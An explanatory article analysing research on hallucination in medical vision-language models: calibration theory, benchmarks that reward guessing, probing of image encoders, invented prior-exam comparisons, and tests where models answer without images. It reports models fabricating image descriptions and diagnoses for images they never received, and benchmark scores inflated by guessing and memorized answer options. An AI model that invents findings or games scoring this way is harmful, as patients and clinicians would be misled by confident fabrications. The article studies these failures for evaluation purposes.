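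Kalai and colleagues conclude that errors are inevitable only for base models, which have had only pretraining. Further training can teach a model to abstain, but this makes it less calibrated in this sense. They reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning but less so afterwards. Most medical models people use have had further training, so the theorem does not set a minimum error rate for them.

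The factor of two also depends on the number of possible answers. For multiple-choice questions with exactly one right answer and no option to abstain, Kalai and colleagues prove a version without δ, with a factor of 2 × (1 − 1/C) for C options. The factor is 1 for two options and 1.5 for four, and it approaches 2 as the number of options grows. In this simplified setting, the guaranteed difference between judging and generating disappears for yes/no questions and is largest when many answers are possible, as in a report.

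The theorem cannot be used to predict how often a model like MedGemma will make errors in its reports. Its judging task uses the model's probabilities and randomly chosen errors, not yes/no answers about a patient's X-ray, so the theorem does not justify doubling a yes/no error rate to estimate the error rate in reports. It also gives only a minimum for the rate of generated errors, so a model that judges perfectly could still generate many.

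Kalai and colleagues ran no tests with images, although a prompt could formally include an image as tokens. They also prove a related result for facts without any pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A visible effusion has a pattern that a model can learn, so the closest parallel in a radiology report is a detail that the image does not contain, such as the date of an operation or an earlier scan.

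### Accuracy scores reward guessing

If further training can teach a model to abstain, why do models still state so many falsehoods? Kalai and colleagues blame the tests developers use to choose and promote their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, so guessing scores higher than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right.

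They compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions without images.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer lost a point, GPT-5-mini would score −5 points per 100 questions and o4-mini −56. When both models were instructed to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini had the higher accuracy, 21.8% against 20.2%. Its lower accuracy in the first test therefore came from abstaining rather than from having less knowledge.

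Only one of the ten popular benchmarks the team reviewed gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Medical yes/no tests usually have the same flaw, since a model gets no credit for replying "the image is too poor to tell".

Scores for reports can reward guessing too. CheXpert F1, pooled over many reports, is twice the number of correct positive labels divided by the total number of positive labels in the generated and reference reports. Adding a positive statement with probability q of being right adds 2q to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score whenever q is greater than half the current F1. A model with an F1 of 0.5 would score higher by adding any finding with more than a 25% chance of being present, even though up to three-quarters of these additions could be fabrications.

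Kalai and colleagues show that this incentive exists, but not how much it has affected any particular model. It can't be the only influence on medical reports, because the CT models lost most of their F1 through omissions. Their developers had mostly trained them to imitate radiologists' reports, and this training rewards a model for writing what radiologists usually write.

### Models that reject their own statements

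If judging is easier than generating, a model should sometimes recognize its own errors. Two experiments with LLaVA-1.5-7B, a general model from 2023, suggest this happens with everyday photographs. In *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025), the researchers had the model describe 500 images, then asked it whether each object it had mentioned was in the image. It answered "No" in about 10% of cases. They warn that yes/no benchmarks may underestimate how often a model hallucinates in free text.

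The other experiment, in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), covered only objects the model had invented. In one example, the model mentioned a clock in its caption but correctly answered "No" when asked whether there was one. Both teams think the model follows common word patterns when it writes freely and relies more on the image when it answers a specific question.

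Neither experiment fully establishes this. In the first, a "No" shows that the model's answer contradicts its description, but the answer could be the one that is wrong. In the second, "No" was the correct answer to every question, so a model that always answered "No" would have seemed to recognize all its errors.

Contradictions between a model's answers and its judgments run in both directions. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of ChatGPT, which correctly answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8 but then called "7+8=15" false. In the paper's tests, GPT-4's answers and its later judgments of them were consistent 75.8% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. Consistency was 95.3% for factual questions but only 62.0% for arithmetic puzzles that required planning. These results are more than three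 years old.

In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared how likely small open models are to complete a statement in a given way with how likely they are to agree with that statement when asked. Gemma-2-2B gave "fruit" as its most likely completion of "Olives are a kind of", but answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. It also agreed that a poodle is a mammal, although "mammal" was an unlikely completion of "A poodle is a kind of". As in the poodle example, a model may leave out a true statement that it would confirm if asked, because it is more likely to say something else, such as that a poodle is a dog.

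### Learning to recognize a fact before producing it

One possible reason is that models need less training to recognize a fact than to produce it. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) trained eight open models on sentences stating 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, but never on the test questions. All eight could confirm or reject a proposed answer before they could reliably give the answer themselves. With more training, the gap usually closed.

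The team then continued training on unrelated facts. The models quickly lost the ability to produce the original facts, while their ability to recognize them declined more slowly. Developers often make medical models by training a general model further, so medical models could have a similar loss. However, this experiment used only text and did not test medical models.

In a separate test, the team asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. It gave the right score 50% of the time. When shown a score, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. These percentages are not directly comparable, because random guessing is right half the time on a yes/no question but almost never on a basketball score. Still, if shown one right score and one wrong score for a game, the model would accept only the right one about 70% of the time (0.80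 × 0.88), which is better than its 50% when it had to produce the score. More reasoning did not close the gap.

Models can also be unreliable when judging whether a statement is correct. When Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact with a new version, the models produced the new answer but often confirmed both versions. A high rate of correct "yes" answers can therefore come partly from a tendency to accept contradictory statements.

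### The generative AI paradox

Other research, by contrast, seems to show that models are better at producing good text than at judging it. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets. On ten of them, at least one model wrote better answers than people did but was worse than people at choosing the right answer from a list. When raters preferred GPT-4's answers to human ones, they often mentioned length, elegant style and detail.

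The paradox is about how models compare with humans, so it does not contradict Davidson and colleagues. A model can judge better than it writes and still trail people by more in judging than in writing. Raters may also reward the quality of the writing, which is different from its factual accuracy.

A model's score on a multiple-choice test can depend on how similar the wrong options are to the right one. On a summarization task, GPT-4 chose the right summary 100% of the time when the wrong ones were about other topics, but only 19% of the time when the wrong ones contained subtle errors. The MedGemma developers' skin test used three randomly drawn conditions as wrong options, so it may also have been easier than distinguishing two diseases that look alike.

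This also limits how well a model can check its own reports. It generated its errors because it assigned them a fairly high probability, so it is probably less able to reject them than errors picked at random. A score on easy yes/no questions may therefore overstate how many of its own fabrications it would catch.

### How one error leads to another

A language model chooses each word based partly on the words it has already written, including any false ones. During training, the earlier words usually come from a human author, but when the model writes a report, they are its own. Researchers call this mismatch "exposure bias". It may leave the model with little training in continuing after a mistake. When one error leads to several, researchers call it "snowballing".

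*Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models* includes an answer by LLaVA-Med that shows how this could happen. The answer said that a chest X-ray showed bilateral infiltrates, meaning abnormal material in both lungs. It then explained what infiltrates are and listed possible causes, such as infection. If the patient had no infiltrates, the explanation and the list of causes would still be true in general, but they would make the false finding seem better supported. A score that counted true claims might give the answer two out of three.

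Such snowballing adds errors to reports that already contain one, but it doesn't make reports with errors more common. Suppose the first statement in a report is wrong 10% of the time. The second is wrong 5% of the time if the first is right, but 50% of the time if the first is wrong. The second statement's overall error rate is then 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50%, or 9.5%, almost double the 5% it would be if the first statement had no influence. The share of reports with at least one error is 14.5% either way, because the extra errors all fall in reports whose first statement was already wrong.

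Invented details can also affect the final label. *HIVE* (2026) examined questions that vision-language models answered correctly only after receiving a caption with invented details, and identified invented words that the models had used as core evidence in their reasoning. A label score would count these answers as successes, although part of the reasoning rested on something that was not in the image.

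A model can label a mammogram correctly and still contradict its own description of the image. Radiologists sort mammograms into BI-RADS categories, where 0 means the patient needs more imaging and 1 means the result is normal. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows a mammogram whose correct category was 0. MedGemma described it as normal and chose category 1, which was wrong but consistent with its description. InternVL also described it as normal but chose category 0, which was scored as fully correct even though it contradicted the description.

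## Where is image information lost on the way to the text?

A vision-language model can fail to report a pneumothorax (collapsed lung) because its image encoder did not capture the finding or because a later stage did not put it into words. The output looks the same either way, so researchers examine the vectors inside the model, mostly by a method called probing.

### How probing works

Each layer of a model turns the image into a new set of vectors. To probe a layer, a researcher freezes the model, collects that layer's vectors for a set of labelled images, and trains a small classifier to predict the labels from them. If the classifier can separate new X-rays with a pneumothorax from those without one, the vectors still contain information about pneumothorax. Repeating this at every layer shows roughly where the information weakens.

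A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information when it writes its answers. The probe may also have learned to detect something that accompanies the finding, such as a chest tube. A failed probe is inconclusive too, because the layer may store the information in a form that a small classifier cannot read.

### Fourteen models and three kinds of image

In *Lost in the Hype* (April 2026), Zhu, Zheng and colleagues probed 14 open medical models, including three versions of MedGemma. They used 780 breast ultrasound images (normal, benign or malignant), 746 CT images with or without COVID-19, and 5,856 chest X-rays of children aged one to five, with or without pneumonia. They compared the models with 23 conventional image classifiers, which output only a label. The best medical models struggled to match even the average classifier.

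*LLM is Not All You Need* (2026) reports a similar result on four medical datasets, some of which contained text instead of images. Older methods, including the image classifier ResNet-50, performed best overall, ahead of Gemini 2.5 and fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3.

The most direct comparison in *Lost in the Hype* uses the same encoder in three ways. Zhu and colleagues probed its last layer, fine-tuned the whole language model to answer in words, and trained the encoder alone as an ordinary classifier. The table gives accuracy for MedGemma 1.5 4B and for ShizhenGPT-7B-VL, a model for traditional Chinese medicine.

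| Model and images | Probe on the encoder | Whole model, answering in words | Encoder trained as a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 1.5, breast ultrasound | 86.0% | 89.3% | 93.3% |
| MedGemma 1.5, COVID-19 CT | 81.3% | 83.7% | 89.1% |
| MedGemma 1.5, child chest X-ray | 69.9% | 70.0% | 85.2% |
| ShizhenGPT, breast ultrasound | 84.7% | 86.0% | 89.3% |
| ShizhenGPT, COVID-19 CT | 79.8% | 81.3% | 81.3% |
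| ShizhenGPT, child chest X-ray | 74.5% | 73.7% | 88.3% |

On the chest X-rays, the encoder scored about 15 points higher as a plain classifier than as part of a language model. The other differences are less certain because, judging by the published percentages, the ultrasound and CT test sets had only about 150 and 200 images, so a three-point difference can amount to five or six images.

The 70% accuracy on chest X-rays is also worse than it looks. The first MedGemma 4B had an accuracy of 70.5% and an F1 of 80.9 on this test, which implies that correct "pneumonia" answers made up 62.5% of the test images and correct "normal" answers only 8%. Normal X-rays make up 27% of the full dataset, so the model probably labeled most normal test images as pneumonia, even after training on this task.

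These results cast doubt on the premise that medical vision-language models classify well and are unreliable only in free text. Medical training did not help much. After fine-tuning on the three datasets, MedGemma 4B was on average 1.7 points less accurate than Gemma 3 4B, the general model it is based on, and MedGemma 1.5 was 1.2 points more accurate.

### Four failure modes

Zhu and colleagues sort the problems they found into four "failure modes", one for each stage between the pixels and the answer. Their evidence is much stronger for some modes than for others.

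The encoder may produce vectors that contain too little information about the disease, and later stages cannot restore what is missing. The child X-rays fit this explanation because a probe on MedGemma 1.5's encoder did no better than the full model. McLaughlin and colleagues likewise found that the encoder vectors of chest X-rays with and without pneumonia overlapped almost completely. The 85.2% after retraining shows that the X-rays contained usable information that the encoder had not been extracting.

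The measurements hardly support the paper's label for the connector, "fidelity loss", which means that fine detail disappears when the connector converts the image vectors for the language model. Probing accuracy was nearly the same before and after the connector, and according to the paper, the connector neither substantially improves nor impairs the relevant information.

Inside the language model, probing accuracy dropped sharply at the first layer and then recovered in some models, stayed flat in others, and declined gradually in others. Zhu and colleagues blame the order in which these models process their input. Each token can draw only on the tokens before it, and the image usually precedes the question, so the model cannot adapt the image vectors to what the user wants to know. This explanation is plausible, but probing alone cannot confirm it.

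The last place a model can fail is the step from its final layer to a word. Written answers rarely matched the accuracy of a probe on the last layer. They were sometimes less accurate and occasionally more accurate, so a good internal representation did not guarantee a correct answer. But for the two models in the table, the written answers were more accurate than the encoder probe in five of six cases. After these models had been trained on the exact task, most of the shortfall was already present at the encoder.

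### What happens without training on the task

Much more image information seems to be lost after the encoder when a model has not been fine-tuned, which is how most users query it. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* compared MedGemma 4B's answers with those of a probe trained on its encoder's features, using only eight labelled examples per class.

| Images | Classes | Probe on the encoder | MedGemma's answers |
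|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal tissue | 9 | 93.5% | 40.6% |
| Blood cells | 8 | 86.3% | 26.8% |
| Organs on abdominal CT | 11 | 71.5% | 21.4% |
| Tissue patches, with or without cancer | 2 | 82.2% | 70.9% |
| Chest X-rays | 5 | 59.3% | 36.1% |

The comparison favors the probe, which had labelled examples of each class, while MedGemma had only the class names. On Fitzpatrick17k, a set of skin photographs, MedGemma chose the right diagnosis 16.7% of the time, and the probe with eight examples per class reached 38.4%. MedGemma's encoder reached 28.4% by matching images to the same disease names without any labelled examples, so about half of the 22-point gap remains when neither method gets examples.

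Part of the problem is connecting what the image shows with the name of a disease. MedGemma labelled nearly all images of lupus erythematosus as basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, although it could describe the typical appearance of both diseases when asked. Adding a short description of each disease to the answer options raised its accuracy on Fitzpatrick17k from 16.7% to 24.0%. Generic skin-related text of the same length made no difference, and attaching the descriptions to the wrong diseases lowered accuracy to 12.7%.

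Asking MedGemma to describe the skin in free text before naming the disease had a similar effect, raising accuracy to 24.8%. The share of the model's attention on image tokens rose from 2.9% to 4.0%. Attention weights measure how strongly a model draws on each token when it computes the next one, but they do not prove that the image determined the answer.

The problem of names also affects systems without a language model. In *Can Common VLMs Rival Medical VLMs?*, Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested MedCLIP, which matches X-rays to phrases, on the CheXpert collection. With disease names as the phrases, its area under the curve was 0.48, slightly worse than chance. A linear probe on the same encoder reached 0.90. But for BiomedCLIP on a set of retina photographs, matching to names scored higher (0.78) than the probe (0.60).

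A strong encoder score, such as MedSigLIP's 0.914 for pleural effusion, therefore says little about what the full model will write.

### Is the answer already inside the model?

Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios (2026), in *MedProb*, make the strongest claim that models contain knowledge missing from their answers. They probed the language model's layers, using the vector of the last input token, which can combine information from the image and the question. On closed questions from three VQA datasets, Gemma 3 4B answered 57.1% correctly on average, while a probe got 79.5%. They conclude that the bottleneck is how testers elicit the models' knowledge, rather than a lack of it.

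The study's controls make the case look weaker. A probe retrained with each question paired with the wrong image still scored 66% to 69% on SLAKE and VQA-RAD, compared with 75% to 84% with the right images. Much of the probe's success therefore came from the questions and from answer patterns in the dataset, a problem that also affects ordinary tests.

The probe was also trained on up to 1,000 labelled examples, while the prompted model was given none. In a fairer comparison, Nourbakhsh and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the full training data before probing them. The probe's average lead was then 5 points on SLAKE (84.7% against 79.5%) and 11 on VQA-RAD (70.3% against 59.5%), and it disappeared on PathVQA. Some usable information seems to go unused, but much less than the first comparison suggested.

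Pneumothorax is a more extreme case. HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, the two models that denied every pneumothorax in the November 2026 audit, also denied it on all 432 X-rays where a radiologist had outlined the air. Yet *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* reports that a probe on their last layers had an area under the curve of 0.75 and 0.72, respectively. The area was 0.85 for Lingshu, which has the same base model and detected 86% of these cases, and 0.89 for MedGemma, which detected 47%.

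The audit describes the finding as "represented internally but suppressed at the output", but "suppressed" is too strong because the probe cannot show that the model would otherwise have used the information. The internal signal was also weaker in the two failing models. On the audit's main set of X-rays, the probe on Qwen's last layer scored only 0.55, and the probes were partly detecting chest tubes.

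Lowering the threshold for a "yes" would not have helped Qwen much either. When the researchers ranked the main set by how strongly Qwen favoured "yes", the area under the curve was 0.59, which is a weak signal. Qwen also strongly favoured "no", giving "yes" an average probability of 2.6% on X-rays that showed a pneumothorax.

### What next-token training rewards

One possible source of such tendencies is the way these models learn to write. During training, the model sees an image and the beginning of a report, and has to predict the next token. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

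loss = −[log P(y₁ | v, x) + log P(y₂ | v, x, y₁) + … + log P(y_T | v, x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)]

Every token has the same weight, so the "no" in "no pneumothorax" counts as much as the "is" in "there is", although only the "no" could change a patient's treatment.

Suppose every training report mentions pneumothorax and 2% of the patients have one. A model that ignores the image and always gives "no" a probability of 98% has an average loss on that word of

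0.98 × 0.020 + 0.02 × 3.91 ≈ 0.10

Reading every X-ray perfectly would lower this loss to zero, so the image can reduce it by at most 0.10 per report. Suppose half the radiologists write "No pneumothorax" and half write "There is no pneumothorax", and that their earlier sentences reveal which form they prefer. A model that learns to predict the form reduces the loss by about 0.69 per report, seven times as much, without getting any better at detecting pneumothorax.

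The loss doesn't prevent a model from learning rare findings, since the lowest possible loss requires both skills. But with limited data and training time, the model will probably first learn what reduces the loss most. The bias can also persist when the model writes. If the image raises the probability of a pneumothorax from 2% to 27%, "no" is still the more likely word, and a model that always picks the most likely word will write "no".

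There is little direct evidence that this causes errors in reports. *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023) measured precision and recall for each disease in generated reports and suggests that a better balance of diseases in the training data could reduce invented findings. In HalluCXR, models most often fabricated common findings and missed rare ones. Both results are correlational, since neither came from changing the balance of the training data. Fractures, for example, may be harder to see as well as rarer.

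Zhu and colleagues blame the text-generation objective for the poor state of the encoders, because training them directly as classifiers worked much better. However, stock phrases cannot explain the result of their fine-tuning, because the target answers were single words such as "Malignant", for which the next-token loss is almost the same formula as a classifier's. The two kinds of training may also have differed in how much of the encoder they could change, because the whole models were fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

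### Comparisons with scans the model never saw

Invented comparisons are the clearest evidence that models copy radiologists' reporting habits. Radiologists usually have a patient's earlier scans and describe findings as "unchanged" or "new from prior exam". *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) explains that a model trained on these reports without the earlier scans still learns to reproduce such statements. Doing so lowers the training loss because the radiologist's text contains the same words.

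These phrases can mislead a doctor even when the rest of the report is correct. They also take the place of useful information, since someone who reads "cardiac size is unchanged" does not learn whether the heart is enlarged.

In *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) counted lines with words such as "stable" or "previous" in 1,383 real reports from MIMIC-CXR and found about 3.4 per report, roughly four lines in ten. A model they trained on the same collection by next-token prediction wrote 1.3 such lines per report, and 52% of its reports had at least one. This keyword count is approximate, but it matched the radiologists' count for 135 of 165 generated reports.

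The 2023 study on visual representations changed the training text to test whether it causes the habit. At first, 43.0% of its model's reports referred to earlier reports that the model had not seen. After the researchers deleted the sentences with such references from the training data and retrained the model, these references fell by 99.8%. CheXpert F1 fell by 4.0%, possibly because some of the deleted sentences also described current findings. The same program chose the sentences to delete and counted the references afterwards, so wording that it failed to recognize could have survived unnoticed.

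Banerjee and colleagues conclude that better data alone cannot solve the problem, which seems to contradict this result, but their model's output is consistent with imitation of its training reports. They had GPT-4 edit the comparisons out of 19,806 training reports, but it removed only about 60% of them, and the paper's counts imply that the edited reports still contained 1.17 lines with comparisons each. After fine-tuning on these reports, the model wrote 1.28 such lines per report.

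Direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor one text in a pair and avoid the other, worked better. Here each pair consisted of an edited report and its original. The standard version also weights all tokens equally, so it penalizes the correct lines of a rejected report along with the invented comparison. Giving the lines unrelated to the comparison half weight reduced these comparisons most, to 0.28 lines per report. But when a radiologist or radiology resident checked 33 cases, they found clinically significant errors in 28 of that model's reports, compared with 21 before the extra training.

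## Can a model answer correctly without using the image?

In March 2026, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford tested models without giving them any images (*Mirage*). The models usually described an image anyway, and they still answered many benchmark questions correctly. A good label score can therefore come partly from the wording of the questions.

### Descriptions of missing images

Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" They sent each question as text only, without mentioning that the image was missing. GPT-5 then judged whether each response acknowledged the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. They call the share of responses that did neither the "mirage rate". It averaged over 60% across the tested models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

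GPT-5 invented a full chest X-ray report that ended with "No acute cardiopulmonary abnormality detected". When asked which tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and both invented a textbook description of the cells.

Telling the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, a common instruction in benchmark prompts, raised most of their mirage rates to between 90% and 100%. The companies' chat apps detected missing images more often than their programming interfaces did, but this advantage disappeared when the prompt said that one file was attached.

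The team also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five types of medical image, 200 times each, without providing any images. The model named a disease more often than it called the image normal or gave no diagnosis. Its frequent answers included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose image failed to upload could therefore get an alarming diagnosis with no basis. The prompt's wording did encourage such answers, because the team wrote that an image was attached and required a "final diagnosis".

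The prompt's wording can also affect whether a model gives a diagnosis without an image. *Hearsay* (2026), a July study of three newer models including GPT-5.4, found that a Claude model diagnosed melanoma in 94% of cases when the prompt mentioned a "skin mole", but refused every time when it mentioned a "skin lesion". In the condition where diagnoses varied most with the patient's demographic details, 66% of Claude's invented diagnoses came with text acknowledging that the image was missing, but a program that reads only the diagnosis field would not pick up that warning.

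### How much of the score remains?

Asadi and colleagues next ran four models on six benchmarks, three of them medical, with and without the images. The prompts stayed the same. They defined a "mirage score":

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

The models' average scores were between 70% and 80%. Benchmark averages ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks towards the top.

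MedXpertQA-MM is a set of 2,000 difficult medical questions with five options each. GPT-5.1 answered 877 of them (43.9%) correctly without images and 65.5% correctly with images. Its mirage score is the accuracy without images divided by the accuracy with images, 43.9/65.5, or 67%.

The two-thirds ratio overstates how much the wording contributed, because it counts lucky guesses as retained accuracy. Random guessing would score 20% on these questions. Subtracting 20 points from both figures gives (43.9 − 20)/(65.5 − 20), or 52%.

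Chance matters even more for yes/no questions, such as the 430 from VQA-RAD that the team used. A model that scored 70% with images and flipped a coin without them would have a mirage score of 71%, although it had learned nothing from the wording. The mirage score can be even higher when one answer is more common. If "yes" is right 81% of the time, a model that scores 90% with images and always says "yes" without them has a mirage score of 90%.

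The table applies the correction for chance to the counts that Asadi and colleagues published for two medical benchmarks with five answer options per question. MicroVQA contains questions about microscope images. The last column gives accuracy with images on a "cleaned" version of each benchmark, which the team made by removing questions that models could answer without the image.

| Benchmark and model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Corrected for chance | With images, cleaned set |
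|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% | 52.3% |
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% | 23.2% |

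Gemini 3 Pro's counts contradict the paper's claim that, in every pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the extra accuracy the images provided. The model scored 37.9% without images on MedXpertQA-MM and gained 39.9 points with them, and on MicroVQA it scored 32.1% and gained 36.7 points. Either the claim is wrong for these pairs or the counts come from a different run.

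Even after the correction, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept more than half of their above-chance accuracy on both benchmarks. Some of this accuracy is legitimate, because many medical questions include the patient's age, symptoms and test results, and a doctor could sometimes make the diagnosis from those alone.

Other benchmarks give very different results. *PathoJev* (2026) presents two pathology models with nearly identical accuracy on PathVQA, 94.6% for the smaller and 95.1% for the larger. Without images, the smaller model fell to 62.1% and the larger only to 86.2%, a difference that was not apparent from their scores with images. On closed questions from *MMBU* (2026), by contrast, five models without images had an average F1 only 0.002 above the 0.18 expected from random answers.

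Test designers can prevent much of this text-only guessing by balancing the answers. For the brain MRI benchmark in *NeuroQA*, Abbasi, Nerrise and colleagues (2026) discarded or thinned out question templates that nearly always had the same answer. Accuracy from text alone fell from over 80% to 44.6%, compared with 39.5% for chance. Balancing the answers did not guarantee that the benchmark was a useful test of reading scans. On the public test set, always giving the most frequent answer to each template scored 49.4%, while the best vision-language model scored 47.5%. Two clinicians who viewed the scans for 100 of the questions averaged 48.9%.

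### A text-only model that beat radiologists

Asadi and colleagues tested how well a model could answer from the wording of the questions alone. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with three billion parameters that can't process images, on 100,000 questions and answers from the training set of ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark on chest X-rays. On a held-out test set, this "super-guesser" beat every frontier model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

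The comparison with radiologists is less impressive than it sounds. The human scores in *ReXVQA* (2025) come from three radiology residents, who were still in training, tested on 200 cases. The best resident scored 77.3%. The super-guesser would be useless for reading an actual X-ray, but it had a large advantage on this test because, unlike the residents, it had been trained on 100,000 questions from the same source and had learned how the questions and answers usually fit together.

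The success of a model without vision is still a serious problem for the benchmark. MedGemma 4B scored 83.2% on ReXVQA, and the benchmark's developers presented its lead over the residents as a milestone at which AI surpassed expert X-ray interpretation. If a model without vision can score higher, MedGemma's score is not enough to establish that it interpreted the X-rays. MedGemma may still have interpreted them, because it could have reached its answers in a different way from the model without vision.

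The patterns that let a model answer without the image are hard to find by inspection. Developers often screen questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. When Asadi and colleagues did this with GPT-5.1, its accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks than when they removed the images without telling it. They suggest that a model that proceeds as if it had an image draws on hidden regularities that it does not use when guessing openly. A simpler possibility is that the instruction made GPT-5.1 more cautious. Memorization may also contribute, since naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy. In either case, screening by open guessing would miss some questions that a model can answer without the image.

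### Cleaning a benchmark

Asadi and colleagues propose a method called B-Clean for comparing a chosen group of models:

1. Run every model on the whole benchmark without images, and without mentioning that they are missing.
2. Remove each question that at least one of the models answered correctly.
3. If desired, train a text-only model on the benchmark's training set and the removed questions, and remove whatever else it can answer.
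4. Run all the models on the remaining questions with images.

With three models and without the third step, this procedure left 514 of the 2,000 questions in MedXpertQA-MM and 240 of the 1,042 in MicroVQA. All scores on both benchmarks dropped (see table), and GPT-5.1 overtook Gemini 2.5 Pro on MedXpertQA-MM.

The number of removed questions overstates how many were flawed. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³), so B-Clean would remove about half of them even if none were flawed. It removed 74% of MedXpertQA-MM and 77% of MicroVQA, so luck could account for much, but not all, of the removal.

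Some of the drop in scores is also expected. Suppose a model uses the image to answer half the questions correctly and makes the same blind guess on the rest with or without it. With five options, it scores 60% on the full benchmark. Cleaning removes the questions it guesses correctly without the image, and it scores 50% on what remains. GPT-5.1's fall on MicroVQA, from 61.5% to 15.4%, is far too large to explain this way. Its final score is below chance, probably because cleaning keeps the questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues therefore warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute measures of ability. They also say they do not claim that models never use images.

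### Microsoft's stress tests

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Microsoft researchers Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from quiz cases published in two medical journals, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). Without the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA cases and from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM cases. Clinicians who reviewed the benchmarks judged most JAMA questions answerable from the text, so the small drop there is due more to the questions than to GPT-5.

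The team then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. A typical question was just "What is the diagnosis?" with five options. The table shows how GPT-5's accuracy changed when the team altered the options.

| Options | Without image | With image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| Same options in a new order | 32.0% | 70.9% |
| Two wrong options replaced | 29.2% | 73.7% |
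| All four wrong options replaced | 20.0% | 90.9% |

The replacements came from unrelated questions, so they should have made the right answer easier to spot if the question itself had hinted at the diagnosis. But without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell to exactly chance, so its earlier success must have depended on the particular set of options. It may have memorized some of these public questions or learned which diagnoses usually appear together. With the image, its accuracy rose to 90.9%, which shows that it did use the image.

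A large drop in score after removing the image can come from refusals rather than good grounding. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on the 175 questions without images because it often refused to answer. Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, replaced the images in 60 Italian exam questions with blank ones. GPT-4o lost 27.9 points, compared with 2.4 to 8.5 for three other models. The team concluded that GPT-4o had the strongest visual grounding, but also reported that its drop was largely due to refusals. Refusing to answer is the right response to a blank image, but it does not show how GPT-4o uses a real image.

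### Swapping the image

Replacing the image with a different real one avoids the problem of refusals. For 40 questions, Gu, Fu and colleagues substituted an image that matched one of the wrong options, so that this option became correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they describe as a collapse. It was still far above the 20% expected by chance, so GPT-5 often did use the new image. The researchers also acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to interpret.

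*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* tested models by asking whether a finding was present, then replacing the X-ray with one from another patient who had either the same label for that finding or the opposite one. A model that reads X-rays well should keep its correct answers when the label is the same and change them when it is the opposite. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that changed.

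| System | New X-ray, same label | New X-ray, opposite label |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med 7B | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 14% | 15% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 24% | 54% |
| Image classifier without a language model | 18% | 60% |

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. Mistral Small 4, a general model, changed some answers, but about equally often whether or not the label changed. MedGemma 1.5 clearly used the image, although it kept nearly half of its correct answers when they should have changed. The classifier, which never receives the question's wording, still kept 40% of its correct answers. Much of MedGemma's failure to change may therefore come from poor image reading or wrong labels rather than from relying on text.

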